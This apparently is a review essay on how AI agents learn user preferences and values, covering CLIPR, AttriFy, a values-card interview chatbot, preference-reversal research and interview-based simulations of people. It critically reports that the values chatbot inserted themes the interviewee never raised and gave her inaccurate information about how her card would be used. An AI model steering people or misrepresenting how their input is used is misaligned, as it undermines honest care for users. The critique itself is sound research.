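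This test can miss serious problems because it detects only drops in accuracy. If a bad rule spoils three decisions in every ten, accuracy stays at 70 per cent and the test does not prompt CLIPR to ask about it. CLIPR always investigates after the first batch, but with α at 1.5, even a complete collapse in accuracy in the second or third batch would not trigger a question. The latest batch counts towards the mean and standard deviation, so its accuracy can never be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean of n batches, which is 1.41 for three batches.

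The procedure also assumes that the user accepts or corrects every decision. The researchers simulated this feedback, but a real user might find it more tiresome than the original interview.

### How well the rules worked

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on requests to a kitchen robot, tidying a house, and fetching drinks and snacks. None of the datasets contained a single person's preferences, so the researchers invented a user with consistent preferences for each, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that user. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four other language models. TidyBot writes rules from examples with correct answers and asks no questions, while CIPHER infers preferences from the user's corrections.

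| Method | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |
| Examples with correct answers in the prompt | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| TidyBot | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| CIPHER (better of two versions) | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| GATE | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

CLIPR had the highest average in each column and needed up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. But the invented users suited CLIPR. The kitchen user's preferences were a list of 57 rules, so the test shows that CLIPR can recover rules from someone whose preferences consist of them. In the tidying task, the user had a favourite place for each type of object. Ten questions can't cover a whole household unless some general principle connects the places, which may be why CLIPR got fewer than half of these choices right.

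The researchers credit CLIPR's advantage over GATE to writing rules instead of keeping the transcript. That may be part of the reason, but CLIPR also learned from feedback on its decisions, which GATE did not receive. A fair test would give the same feedback to both.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in a kitchen task. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five questions. Of the 55 test scenarios, 14 resembled the examples CLIPR was given. The other 41 involved a different occasion, new objects or dietary restrictions, or a setting outside the kitchen.

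| Percentage correct | People, familiar scenarios | People, new scenarios | Simulated user, familiar | Simulated user, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0 | 87.3 | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| GATE | 69.5 | 85.3 | 100 | 96.3 |
| CIPHER | 61.4 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 92.7 |
| No information | – | – | 55.4 | 78.7 |

CLIPR's rules seem to carry over very well to new scenarios, but those scenarios were easy. In the simulated version, a model that knew nothing about the user got 79 per cent of them right. With real people, CLIPR's lead over GATE was significant only in the familiar scenarios, where it was 14.5 points, or about two scenarios out of 14. With a simulated user, GATE did better on those scenarios. Perhaps rules help more when the answers are as untidy as real people's, but the study was not designed to test this.

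Participants found CLIPR less tiring and frustrating than the other two methods, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences. It is unclear how much the accuracy figures reflect those preferences, because the paper describes both questions about the participants' own tastes and a fixed preference profile used for all three methods.

Rules written by one language model often worked with another, and sometimes worked better than the rules the second model wrote itself. Written rules are therefore less likely than a transcript to stop working when a company upgrades its model, but the new model can still interpret a word in them differently.

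### Deciding that a description is too vague

CLIPR's rules contain words such as "healthier" and "lightly sweet", whose meaning depends on the speaker. Researchers on recommender systems call such properties soft attributes. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) represents what a tag means to a particular user as a direction in a mathematical space learned from many people's ratings. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses such directions to ask people about both items and attributes. However, users can't read these directions, so they can't tell how the system interprets "cosy".

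*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriFy, a system that helps users say what they look for in a collection of texts, such as student essays. The aim is to produce definitions that people can inspect. AttriFy first estimates a description's "softness", meaning how many valid interpretations it allows.

A language model writes ten ways to measure the description, and another program converts their short labels into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. AttriFy compares every pair of labels and puts the similarities in a matrix K. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/10, the effective number of different readings is

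V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

V is 1 if all ten readings are the same and 10 if they have nothing in common. The softness score is 100 × (V − 1)/9, rounded to a whole number. At 65 or above, AttriFy asks for clarification before it proposes anything. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a definition and then asks a question. At 30 or below, it proposes a definition and invites the user to suggest something else or change the subject.

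In the researchers' example, a teacher wants essays to "take a clear stance". This has a softness score of 58, so AttriFy proposes a function, a small program that might look for a thesis statement in the first paragraph. The teacher sees a description of what the function measures and can accept, reject or refine it. If the teacher accepts, a table shows every essay's score. AttriFy then asks whether the writer must keep the same position throughout. The teacher says yes, and AttriFy adds this requirement to the description and recalculates the softness score.

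The researchers tested the idea of softness by asking 62 people about 50 descriptions of essays. Descriptions that people interpreted in more ways also received higher softness ratings from others, with a correlation of 0.73. AttriFy's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.74. Individuals agreed much less with each other, so a description that is clear to most people may still be vague to a particular user.

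The score also doesn't measure how much the difference between readings matters. Suppose the ten readings form two groups of five, identical within each group and with nothing in common between the groups. Then V is 2 and the score is only 11, so AttriFy would treat the description as clear even if the two meanings led to opposite decisions. Real paraphrases differ slightly, which would raise the score. Still, an agent acting on the description should weigh each reading by what would go wrong if it acted on that reading and the reading was mistaken, as value-of-information calculations do.

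### What people got from the clarification

Thirty-two people used AttriFy and a simpler chatbot for 15 minutes each. Both tools could write functions and show their results, but the chatbot wrote new functions at every step and didn't measure softness. Participants rated both tools highly, and no difference in the ratings was statistically significant. When asked which they would use again, 12 people chose AttriFy, 16 chose the chatbot and four had no preference.

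Some participants found the questions useful. One said AttriFy made them think about the difference between minor grammar mistakes and errors that affect clarity, but another complained that it "got stuck" on a question about ambiguity that didn't interest them.

Clarification often didn't make descriptions less soft. The softness score rose after 85 of 184 follow-up answers and fell after 89. One person began with strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings, and the score rose from 39 to 62. Each answer made the person's meaning clearer to a human reader but gave a program more things to measure. An agent that keeps asking until the score is low enough could therefore burden people with more questions because they explained themselves well.

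The functions were mostly crude. About 63 per cent relied on fixed lists of words, and another 26 per cent on surface statistics. In a test on 200 essays, 38 per cent of the functions returned zero more than half the time. Yet participants had accepted 88 per cent of AttriFy's proposals and 91 per cent of the chatbot's. A zero can be correct, since many essays may lack the quality in question, but Holter and colleagues also found accepted functions that didn't match what participants had said they wanted, though they have not yet measured how common these mismatches are.

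A language model could apply the teacher's definition directly and would probably identify a clear stance better than a list of words does, but the teacher could no longer see exactly how the model assessed each essay.

### A correct rule with a misunderstood word

A rule specifies what the agent should do, while a definition specifies what a word means to the user. Suppose John, who has high blood pressure, tells his agent that he prefers healthier snacks. The agent writes the rule "Prefer healthier snacks when available", and he approves it. By "healthier", John means low in salt, because that is what his doctor talks about, but the agent takes it to mean low in sugar. When he asks for a snack and the options are salted nuts and a sweetened yoghurt, the agent brings the nuts.

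The rule is correct, and John would approve it again if he reread it, but the agent lacks a definition, such as "healthy means low in salt". With this definition, the agent would choose the yoghurt under the same rule. The definition would not be enough by itself either, because it doesn't specify whether John wants healthy snacks every day or only on weekdays.

If John complained, a system like CLIPR might add "never bring salted nuts" to its list. That rule would fix only this choice, while asking John what he means by the word would also fix the next one, between crisps and a biscuit.

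AttriFy would probably flag "healthy" as vague, since it has many possible readings. But its score measures disagreement among readings that a language model generates, so it can't detect when John gives his own meaning to a word that usually has only one. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) study rules for AI systems such as "minimize harm", where "harm" might cover only physical injury or emotional injury too. By rewriting ambiguous rules, they made a panel of language models agree more often on whether a response complied. This remedy has the same limit for a personal rule, because the models could all agree on a meaning that isn't the user's.

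### Rules that reach too far

CLIPR's sample rules are broader than the answers they are based on. The user answered "Cold, always" when asked about drinks with a meal, but the rule covers every drink, including cocoa at bedtime. "After 2 pm" became "after lunch", which would deny the user a coffee at one o'clock. The snack rule doesn't mention the user's diet, so the agent wouldn't know to reconsider the rule when the diet ends.

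The study with people could hardly detect such errors, because its new scenarios changed the setting but still tested the same seven preferences. They therefore mostly rewarded applying a rule widely. A better test would include situations where a rule should no longer apply.

Language models often fail to recognise when a stored preference is irrelevant to a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's liking for strongly rhythmic music and recommends it when the user wants help falling asleep. People recognised that a stored preference was irrelevant 86 per cent of the time, while four language models did so only 6 to 38 per cent of the time, even though the prompt told the models to consider whether the preference applied. GPT-5, the newest of the four, is from 2025 and scored 12 per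 cent.

Condensing a conversation can also remove details an agent needs to judge when a preference applies. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases such as a user who likes concise writing but needs a detailed report for a team. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79 per cent correctly with the full conversation, but only 28 and 33 per cent with extracts from two memory systems, Mem0 and LightMem. The share of answers that wrongly followed the old preference rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points, so most of the additional errors must have had another cause, perhaps missing details about the task. The model did slightly better with two other memory systems than with the full conversation, which suggests that the problem is how some systems condense it.

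If every rule were narrow, the agent would miss some related cases where the user's preference also applies. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that language models follow a preference less well when they have to infer it from a related one with the same underlying reason. Storing the reason with the rule could help the agent recognize these cases, and also avoid applying the rule where it doesn't fit. If the agent knew that the user wanted healthier snacks because of a diet, it could apply the preference to desserts too and drop it when the diet ended.

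*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions, much as Wolff's default logic would but in ordinary language. The system learns from users' corrections to coding agents and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear. In a test with six language models and 29 preferences, the agents complied 32 per cent of the time without rules, 55 per cent with a plain list of rules, and 70 per cent when the rules had an explicit scope and a program checked the agents' work against them. The test added scope and checking together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Checking would also be harder for a coach, since a program can detect whether a temporary file still exists but not whether a walk was relaxing.

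### Whether users can correct what they read

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested whether people's corrections make a user model more accurate. In one experiment, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it suggested about them, for example that they liked emotional depth. They could keep each statement, delete it, or change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers compared how accurately the model predicted held-out choices with and without these corrections.

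| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

People can improve a model's predictions about them by editing plain-language statements, but only by a few points. The benefit was greatest after the first few choices, when the model had little other information. Keeping or deleting statements about films didn't improve the predictions, but participants still clearly preferred the profile that included their edits, possibly just because they liked seeing their own corrections in it.

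CLIPR's users approved their rules as readily as AttriFy's users accepted their functions. Showing people what an entry leads to would be more informative than asking them to approve it. John might not question the word "healthier", but he would notice salted nuts at the top of a list of suggested snacks. Holter and colleagues propose something similar for essays. Someone who asked for plenty of adjectives might reconsider after reading the highest-scoring essays.

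## A chatbot that helps people write down what they value

People's words for their values are at least as vague as "healthier". If John says he values honesty, he may mean that he admits what he doesn't know, that he takes care not to be misunderstood, or that he speaks from the heart even when it is risky. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* treats these as three different values and presents a chatbot that interviews people to find out what they mean. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, built the chatbot on GPT-4 with funding from OpenAI. They wanted to collect values that could shape a model's answers to everyone, but a support agent could use a similar interview to learn about one person.

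### Values as things to pay attention to

The paper defines values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental, a definition that comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate enough for the conversation they hope to have. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cherishes about friendship.

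To make this definition usable, the researchers draw on theories that treat a choice as a series of small comparisons. Whatever a person pays attention to while comparing options is an "attentional policy". A policy is "constitutive" if the person considers paying attention to that thing part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A "values card" gives the set a title and a short summary.

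A card is more informative than the word "honesty" because a reader can see whether two people mean the same thing by the word and can judge a chatbot's reply against each line. The researchers also argue that a card is harder to fake than a slogan, since only someone who has lived by a value knows what to pay attention to. This argument would be more convincing if people wrote their own cards, because when GPT-4 writes the list, the person only has to recognise it as plausible.

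The definition also excludes much of what a coach needs to know. Two of the seven values that Berka's agent offered blind travellers, wealth and time-management, would usually count as instrumental. So would John's wish to lower his blood pressure, if he wants that only to live longer. A coach could therefore use a card to judge what John would find worthwhile, but would still need a record of his medical goals and the pool's opening hours.

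### From a slogan to a card

Participants picked one of three questions that somebody might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, somebody asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. The chatbot asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

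People usually answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what they pay attention to when they make similar choices, or what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If that doesn't work, it asks for a story from their own lives, or about someone they admire and what that person would notice. This resembles laddering, except that it ends with a list of things to notice instead of the name of a value. The chatbot is supposed to check that the items on the list are not just means to something else before it produces a card. The participant can ask it to change the card.

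The paper includes a complete interview with the participant whose first answer about abortion was rated the most ideological by a language model. She wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked for a decision from her own life, and she replied with a commandment. When it asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. A questionnaire would be unlikely to have produced that answer. She added that she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

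The chatbot then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The table paraphrases the card's four lines and compares them with what she had said.

| ChatGPT should pay attention to | Closest statement in the interview |
|---|---|
| Situations where a user's religious beliefs guide a decision | The Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance |
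| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when the user follows religious principles | Reading the Bible makes her more confident, which she said after the chatbot asked whether it did |
| Actions that fit the user's beliefs | The Bible keeps Christians on the right path |
| The consequences of not following those beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions |

She had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card leaves out other people's feelings, which she did mention and the chatbot repeated back to her twice. The card is also almost as much of a rule as her first answer, so the interview does not seem to have found the value behind the rule. She may not have had one in the researchers' sense. For some believers, obeying God is itself the reason to follow a rule, and asking what good thing the rule protects assumes there is another reason.

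She did notice a different problem, and approved the card only on condition that the user was a Christian, because she believed other religions were false. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users, although the study's purpose was to collect values for a model that serves everyone. When it asked again whether she was satisfied, she said no. She could in principle edit the card, but the chatbot instead narrowed its question to her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript contains no revised card.

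### What 500 Americans thought of their cards

The researchers recruited about 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of the participants finished the interview and the steps that followed it within 15 minutes.

In those steps, the researchers combined the cards through a process they call moral graph elicitation. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another, such as a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and tries to spark curiosity instead. Participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral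 graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to rank the values by the arrows pointing to them. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants' judgements.

The survey results were very favourable. The figure for clearer thinking comes from an earlier report on the study, by Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) in *OpenAI x DFT*, and the other figures come from the paper.

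| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Completed a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89% |
| Felt well represented by their card after the researchers had merged similar ones | 95% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Thought their value ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |

People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. This is an achievement, because a chatbot that questions people's convictions could easily offend them. The process also scored better than two online deliberations, each with 300 people, in which participants voted on short statements. But the processes differed in so many ways that we can't tell whether the cards caused the higher scores.

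Approval of a card is weaker evidence than it seems from these figures. According to the paper's appendix, the program compared each new card with the existing ones before showing it. If it found a match, the participant saw the existing card and rated how well it represented them. About 485 people completed a card, but only 85 different values remained, so around 400 people must have ended up with a card that began in somebody else's interview. People can share values, but if they readily approve cards based on a stranger's answers, their approval can't show that the chatbot understood them as individuals.

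Participants also saw a selection of cards and said which ones ChatGPT would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. The researchers conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but the similar rates could also mean that the cards are too general for anyone to object to.

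The study needed a control group that rated cards chosen at random. *AI and My Values* (2026) includes a similar comparison, in which people rated answers from several AI imitations of themselves, one with values opposite to theirs, before learning which was which. Researchers could also test whether a card predicts a person's decisions. In the protocol of *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people play a role-playing game with dilemmas about privacy, and a language model helps write a moral profile of each player. Researchers then test whether the profile predicts the player's decisions in new scenarios.

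People may not like what an AI system does with their card, even if the card is accurate. Edelman and Klingefjord point out that participants judged only the process. They expect satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences. Participants also described how a chatbot should advise a stranger, which may differ from how they want it to advise them.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has since pursued several uses of the method. In December 2023, it offered a chatbot to help people with New Year's resolutions, which is close to what a support agent does. Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, describes a $5,550 grant towards training an open model on synthetic data, which a program generates in place of interviews. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose assistants that ask what "healthy living" means to a user, who might mean enjoying physical activity rather than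 getting better test results. But they still list as an open question whether values collected this way can guide an agent as users would want.

### Whether there was a value to find

The interview assumes that people have a value for the chatbot to find. Experiments on preferences give some reason for doubt. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein, a fellow psychologist, ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

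| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players chose each bet about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they set a higher price on the riskier bet about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent still set a higher price on the riskier one. If players had a settled preference between the two, at least one of the questions did not elicit it.

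Slovic's explanation is that each question draws attention to different features. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. In a later experiment, people whose answers conflicted spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when they set a price than when they chose. Values cards are supposed to record what a person pays attention to, but the interviewer's question may have directed that attention.

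Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals, for example by raising the stakes and putting the money on the table. They finally succeeded in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and faced a harsh penalty for inconsistency. A 15-minute interview has none of these features, though a coach that John uses every day could at least provide repetition and feedback.

The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in so that the two were equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. An agent that asked only one of these questions would have recorded with some confidence how much people value safety, but would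 have reached nearly the opposite conclusion had it asked the other.

People can still have firm values even when they can't express them consistently in dollars. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a financial loss to society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and the other with a loss of $10,000. Both groups rated a death from alcohol at about 0.9 times the loss they were given, and the two groups' average ratings across all the causes had a correlation of 0.94. The groups agreed closely about which deaths were more serious, but the dollar values implied by their answers differed by a factor of 100.

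The woman in the abortion interview similarly had firm convictions, but probably not in the form of four instructions for a chatbot. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and have to work it out from more basic values. As they do, they look for cues, which can be helpful or manipulative. Fischhoff (2005) breaks the task into steps that run from understanding the question to deriving a specific value from more basic ones. A person can go wrong at any of these steps, so an agent that expects finished values will read too much into an answer, while one that expects nothing will dismiss a conviction because the person expressed it badly.

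On this view, it is hard to tell whether the 71 per cent who found the process clarifying discovered what they already valued, or formed an opinion during the interview and felt clearer because they now had one.

### When help becomes steering

Forming a view during an interview isn't necessarily bad. If John has never thought about why he wants to be fit, a good question may help him more than being left alone. Gregory and colleagues argue that designers of environmental surveys should think of themselves as architects helping to build a value, not archaeologists digging one up. There is no finished value to compare the answer with, so the designers have to defend the procedure, for instance by showing that it covered everything that matters to people about a forest or a lake. Slovic cites a similar argument about medicine by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. A doctor who explains the options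 and asks what a patient wants is already helping to form the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

People can also make good use of conflicting answers. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports on two forums where West German citizens discussed energy policy. Their intuitive judgements often conflicted with the results of a formal model based on their stated values, but they were eager to resolve the conflicts and did. A support agent could ask John about the same matter in two ways and show him where his answers conflict.

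This kind of help is hard to tell from steering, in which the questioner supplies the view. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* page, the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds". The loyalty and blessing in the published interview suggest that this check is unreliable. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves warn that after a long dialogue, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted. Their warning is about systems that store values as ordinary text, but an interview that leads to a values card is also a long dialogue.

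One safeguard against steering is to offer neutral alternatives. The chatbot asked the woman whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both. Asking "What changes for you when you read it?" would have let her supply the answer. The chatbot could also have shown her two cards, one about obeying God and one about considering other people's feelings, and let her choose, combine or reject them. To measure steering, researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers that run on different models or follow different instructions, then compare how much the cards depend on the interviewer and how much on the person.

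A value that John really holds should also last after the conversation ends. To test this, a new interviewer that has not seen his card could repeat the interview a month later. The two cards should resemble each other more than they resemble strangers' cards. This test has limits, because John may just remember what the first card said. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants also stuck to their inconsistent preferences even when this let the experimenters take money from them repeatedly. A change is not always a failure, either. The woman in the interview had once supported abortion rights, and saw her change of mind as a sign of maturity. The researchers' definition of wisdom is useful here, since someone who has learned something can usually say what the old value missed.

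Finally, John should still endorse the card after he has had time to think about it and seen what it leads to, such as three suggestions his coach would make because of it. He should also know which words were his and which were the chatbot's. The woman's final "yes" meets none of these conditions. She gave it within minutes, after saying no, and with false information about how the researchers would use her card.

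A persuasive chatbot could still pass the last two tests, because people can keep a view that someone talked them into and be grateful for it. Comparing interviewers is therefore the most important test, especially when the interviewer has something to gain. Suppose a gym provides John's coach, and the coach asks mostly about the company and encouragement he gets from group classes. He may enjoy both, and a month later he may still endorse every line of the card. But perhaps only an interviewer with nothing to sell would have asked about the evenings he would rather spend walking alone.

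## Using long interviews to predict a person's later answers

The main evidence for the values cards was that people approved of them, but people approve of descriptions of themselves rather easily. A harder test is to interview someone and then predict answers they give elsewhere. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran this test with 1,052 Americans. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict how that person had answered surveys and played economic games. As in the GATE study, the model did not see the answers it was predicting.

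The study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which used GPT-4o to make the predictions. The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, and the results below are for that model. Five of the eleven authors have a stake in companies that simulate people, though the data were collected before those companies were founded.

### The interview

The researchers wanted a script written by outsiders, so that they couldn't tailor it to their tests. They shortened one from the American Voices Project, which interviews people across the United States about their lives. The AI voice begins by asking for the story of the participant's life, allowing about ten minutes. It then asks about family, neighbourhood, work, the police, politics, race, health, religion and money. The script has 99 questions, each with a time limit. The last question, "What do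 you value the most in your life?", gets 80 seconds, while the one about what makes it easy or hard to stay healthy gets 65.

After each answer, GPT-4o either moved on to the next question or wrote a follow-up. If a participant said they were a dentist, it moved on. If someone mentioned growing up in New Hampshire and enjoying nature there, it might ask about a favourite trail. Language models handled very long prompts poorly, so the program gave GPT-4o only the latest part of the conversation and a page of running notes, such as the participant's birthplace and a guess that they were "outdoorsy". The average interview contained 82 follow-up questions and about 6,500 words from the participant.

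Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions. They also took a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and played five games for real money. In one, they decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the test and the games. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated a question from the interview, which left 150.

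| Information given to the model | Survey answers predicted correctly | Personality (correlation) | Games (average error, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
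| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *For comparison:* the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The interview helped a good deal in predicting people's answers to the survey and the personality test. The paragraphs people wrote about themselves predicted those answers no better than five demographic facts did, which fits the GATE finding that people writing on their own leave out much of what a model needs.

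Participants took the survey soon after the interview, so they may have tried to stay consistent with what they had just said. This can't explain much of the result, because the interview still predicted 68.5 per cent of the answers they gave two weeks later.

### Normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even an excellent model of someone will miss some of their answers. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the share of a person's answers that the model predicts correctly by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. If a model correctly predicts 68 per cent of Hana's answers and Hana repeats 80 per cent of her answers, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

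The 2024 version became known for a score of 0.85 on the survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, cautions that the score is not a raw rate of agreement. With Opus 5.5, the score is 0.88 using the interview, 0.77 using demographics, and 0.92 using both the interview and survey answers.

These scores look less impressive beside a program that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. That program gets 59.3 per cent right, a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. People's own consistency is about 20 percentage points higher. With the two-hour interview, the model gained 10 of those points, about half the gap. Adding the survey answers brought this to two thirds.

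The ratio also isn't a true percentage, because it can exceed 1. Suppose John is undecided about a question and says yes at random 80 per cent of the time. Two of his answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. Unstable answers therefore inflate the model's score. This may be why the normalised personality score for the interview and survey answers together is 1.00, although the raw correlation of 0.86 is below the participants' own 0.95. Park and colleagues now put the raw figures first, which is an improvement.

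### What the transcripts contained

To find out where the predictions came from, the researchers had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and look for the answer to each survey question. It found the answer stated outright for about 10 per cent of the questions, and either stated or implied for 41 per cent. For example, if someone has been on disability benefits for 17 years, that implies they probably have no supervisor at work.

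The share was 70 per cent for questions about facts and behaviour but only 24 per cent for questions about social and moral attitudes, the part of the survey closest to values. On attitudes, the participants' other survey answers were the better guide. When a transcript doesn't contain an opinion, the model may have to infer it from a broader statement. For example, one participant said they were very liberal in almost all situations, and Opus 5.5 inferred a view on the death penalty from this. Such an inference will be right for most liberals, but the people it gets wrong have the most to gain from an agent that asks.

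Much of the interview was unnecessary for these predictions. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, though, because the remaining fifth still came from all over a two-hour conversation. When they replaced the full transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7 per cent. Designers who want a user model people can read may therefore be able to replace a long transcript with a page of notes and lose little accuracy, at least when predicting survey answers.

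Data about other people could also replace much of the interview. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on participants' demographics, personality tests and other survey answers. Given about 200 people's answers to the question it had to predict, the model reached 69.8 per cent, slightly more than Opus 5.5 did with the interview. CAPE, the system that learned which preferences go together, gained most of its advantage in a similar way.

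Prediction was weakest in the games, the only test in which participants' choices affected how much money they earned. The interview didn't help there. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and the errors with each description of a person were almost the same, between 0.27 and 0.29. Opus 5.5 tended to expect people to choose what would earn them the most money, and more information about them did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Another possible explanation is that the interview script covered nothing similar to the games, and no transcript mentioned how the person would play.

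### Accurate on average, poor at telling people apart

A digital twin is a language model that answers in place of a particular person, using detailed information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They invited these people to 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms, and asked the twins the same questions.

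| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Twins given the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The answers did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak.

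An invented example shows how accuracy of 0.75 can go with no ability to tell people apart. Hana, John and Marek rate how much they like walking from 1 to 5:

| | Hana | John | Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Twin's prediction | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Each prediction is one point off on a scale with a range of four, so accuracy is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. But the correlation between the two rows is zero. The twin makes the same prediction for Hana and Marek, whose answers differ the most, and a higher one for John. A program that predicted 4 for everyone would score 0.83, so high accuracy on a question may only mean that most people answer it alike.

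This also explains part of the gap between these results and the personality correlations of 0.8 and above that Park and colleagues report. Their correlations compare the five trait scores within one person. If most people are more agreeable than neurotic, a model that gives everybody this typical profile will do well. Peng and colleagues instead check, for each question, whether people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. When Park and colleagues calculated personality correlations this way, the figure for the interview fell from 0.83 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for participants' own retest. In the games it fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

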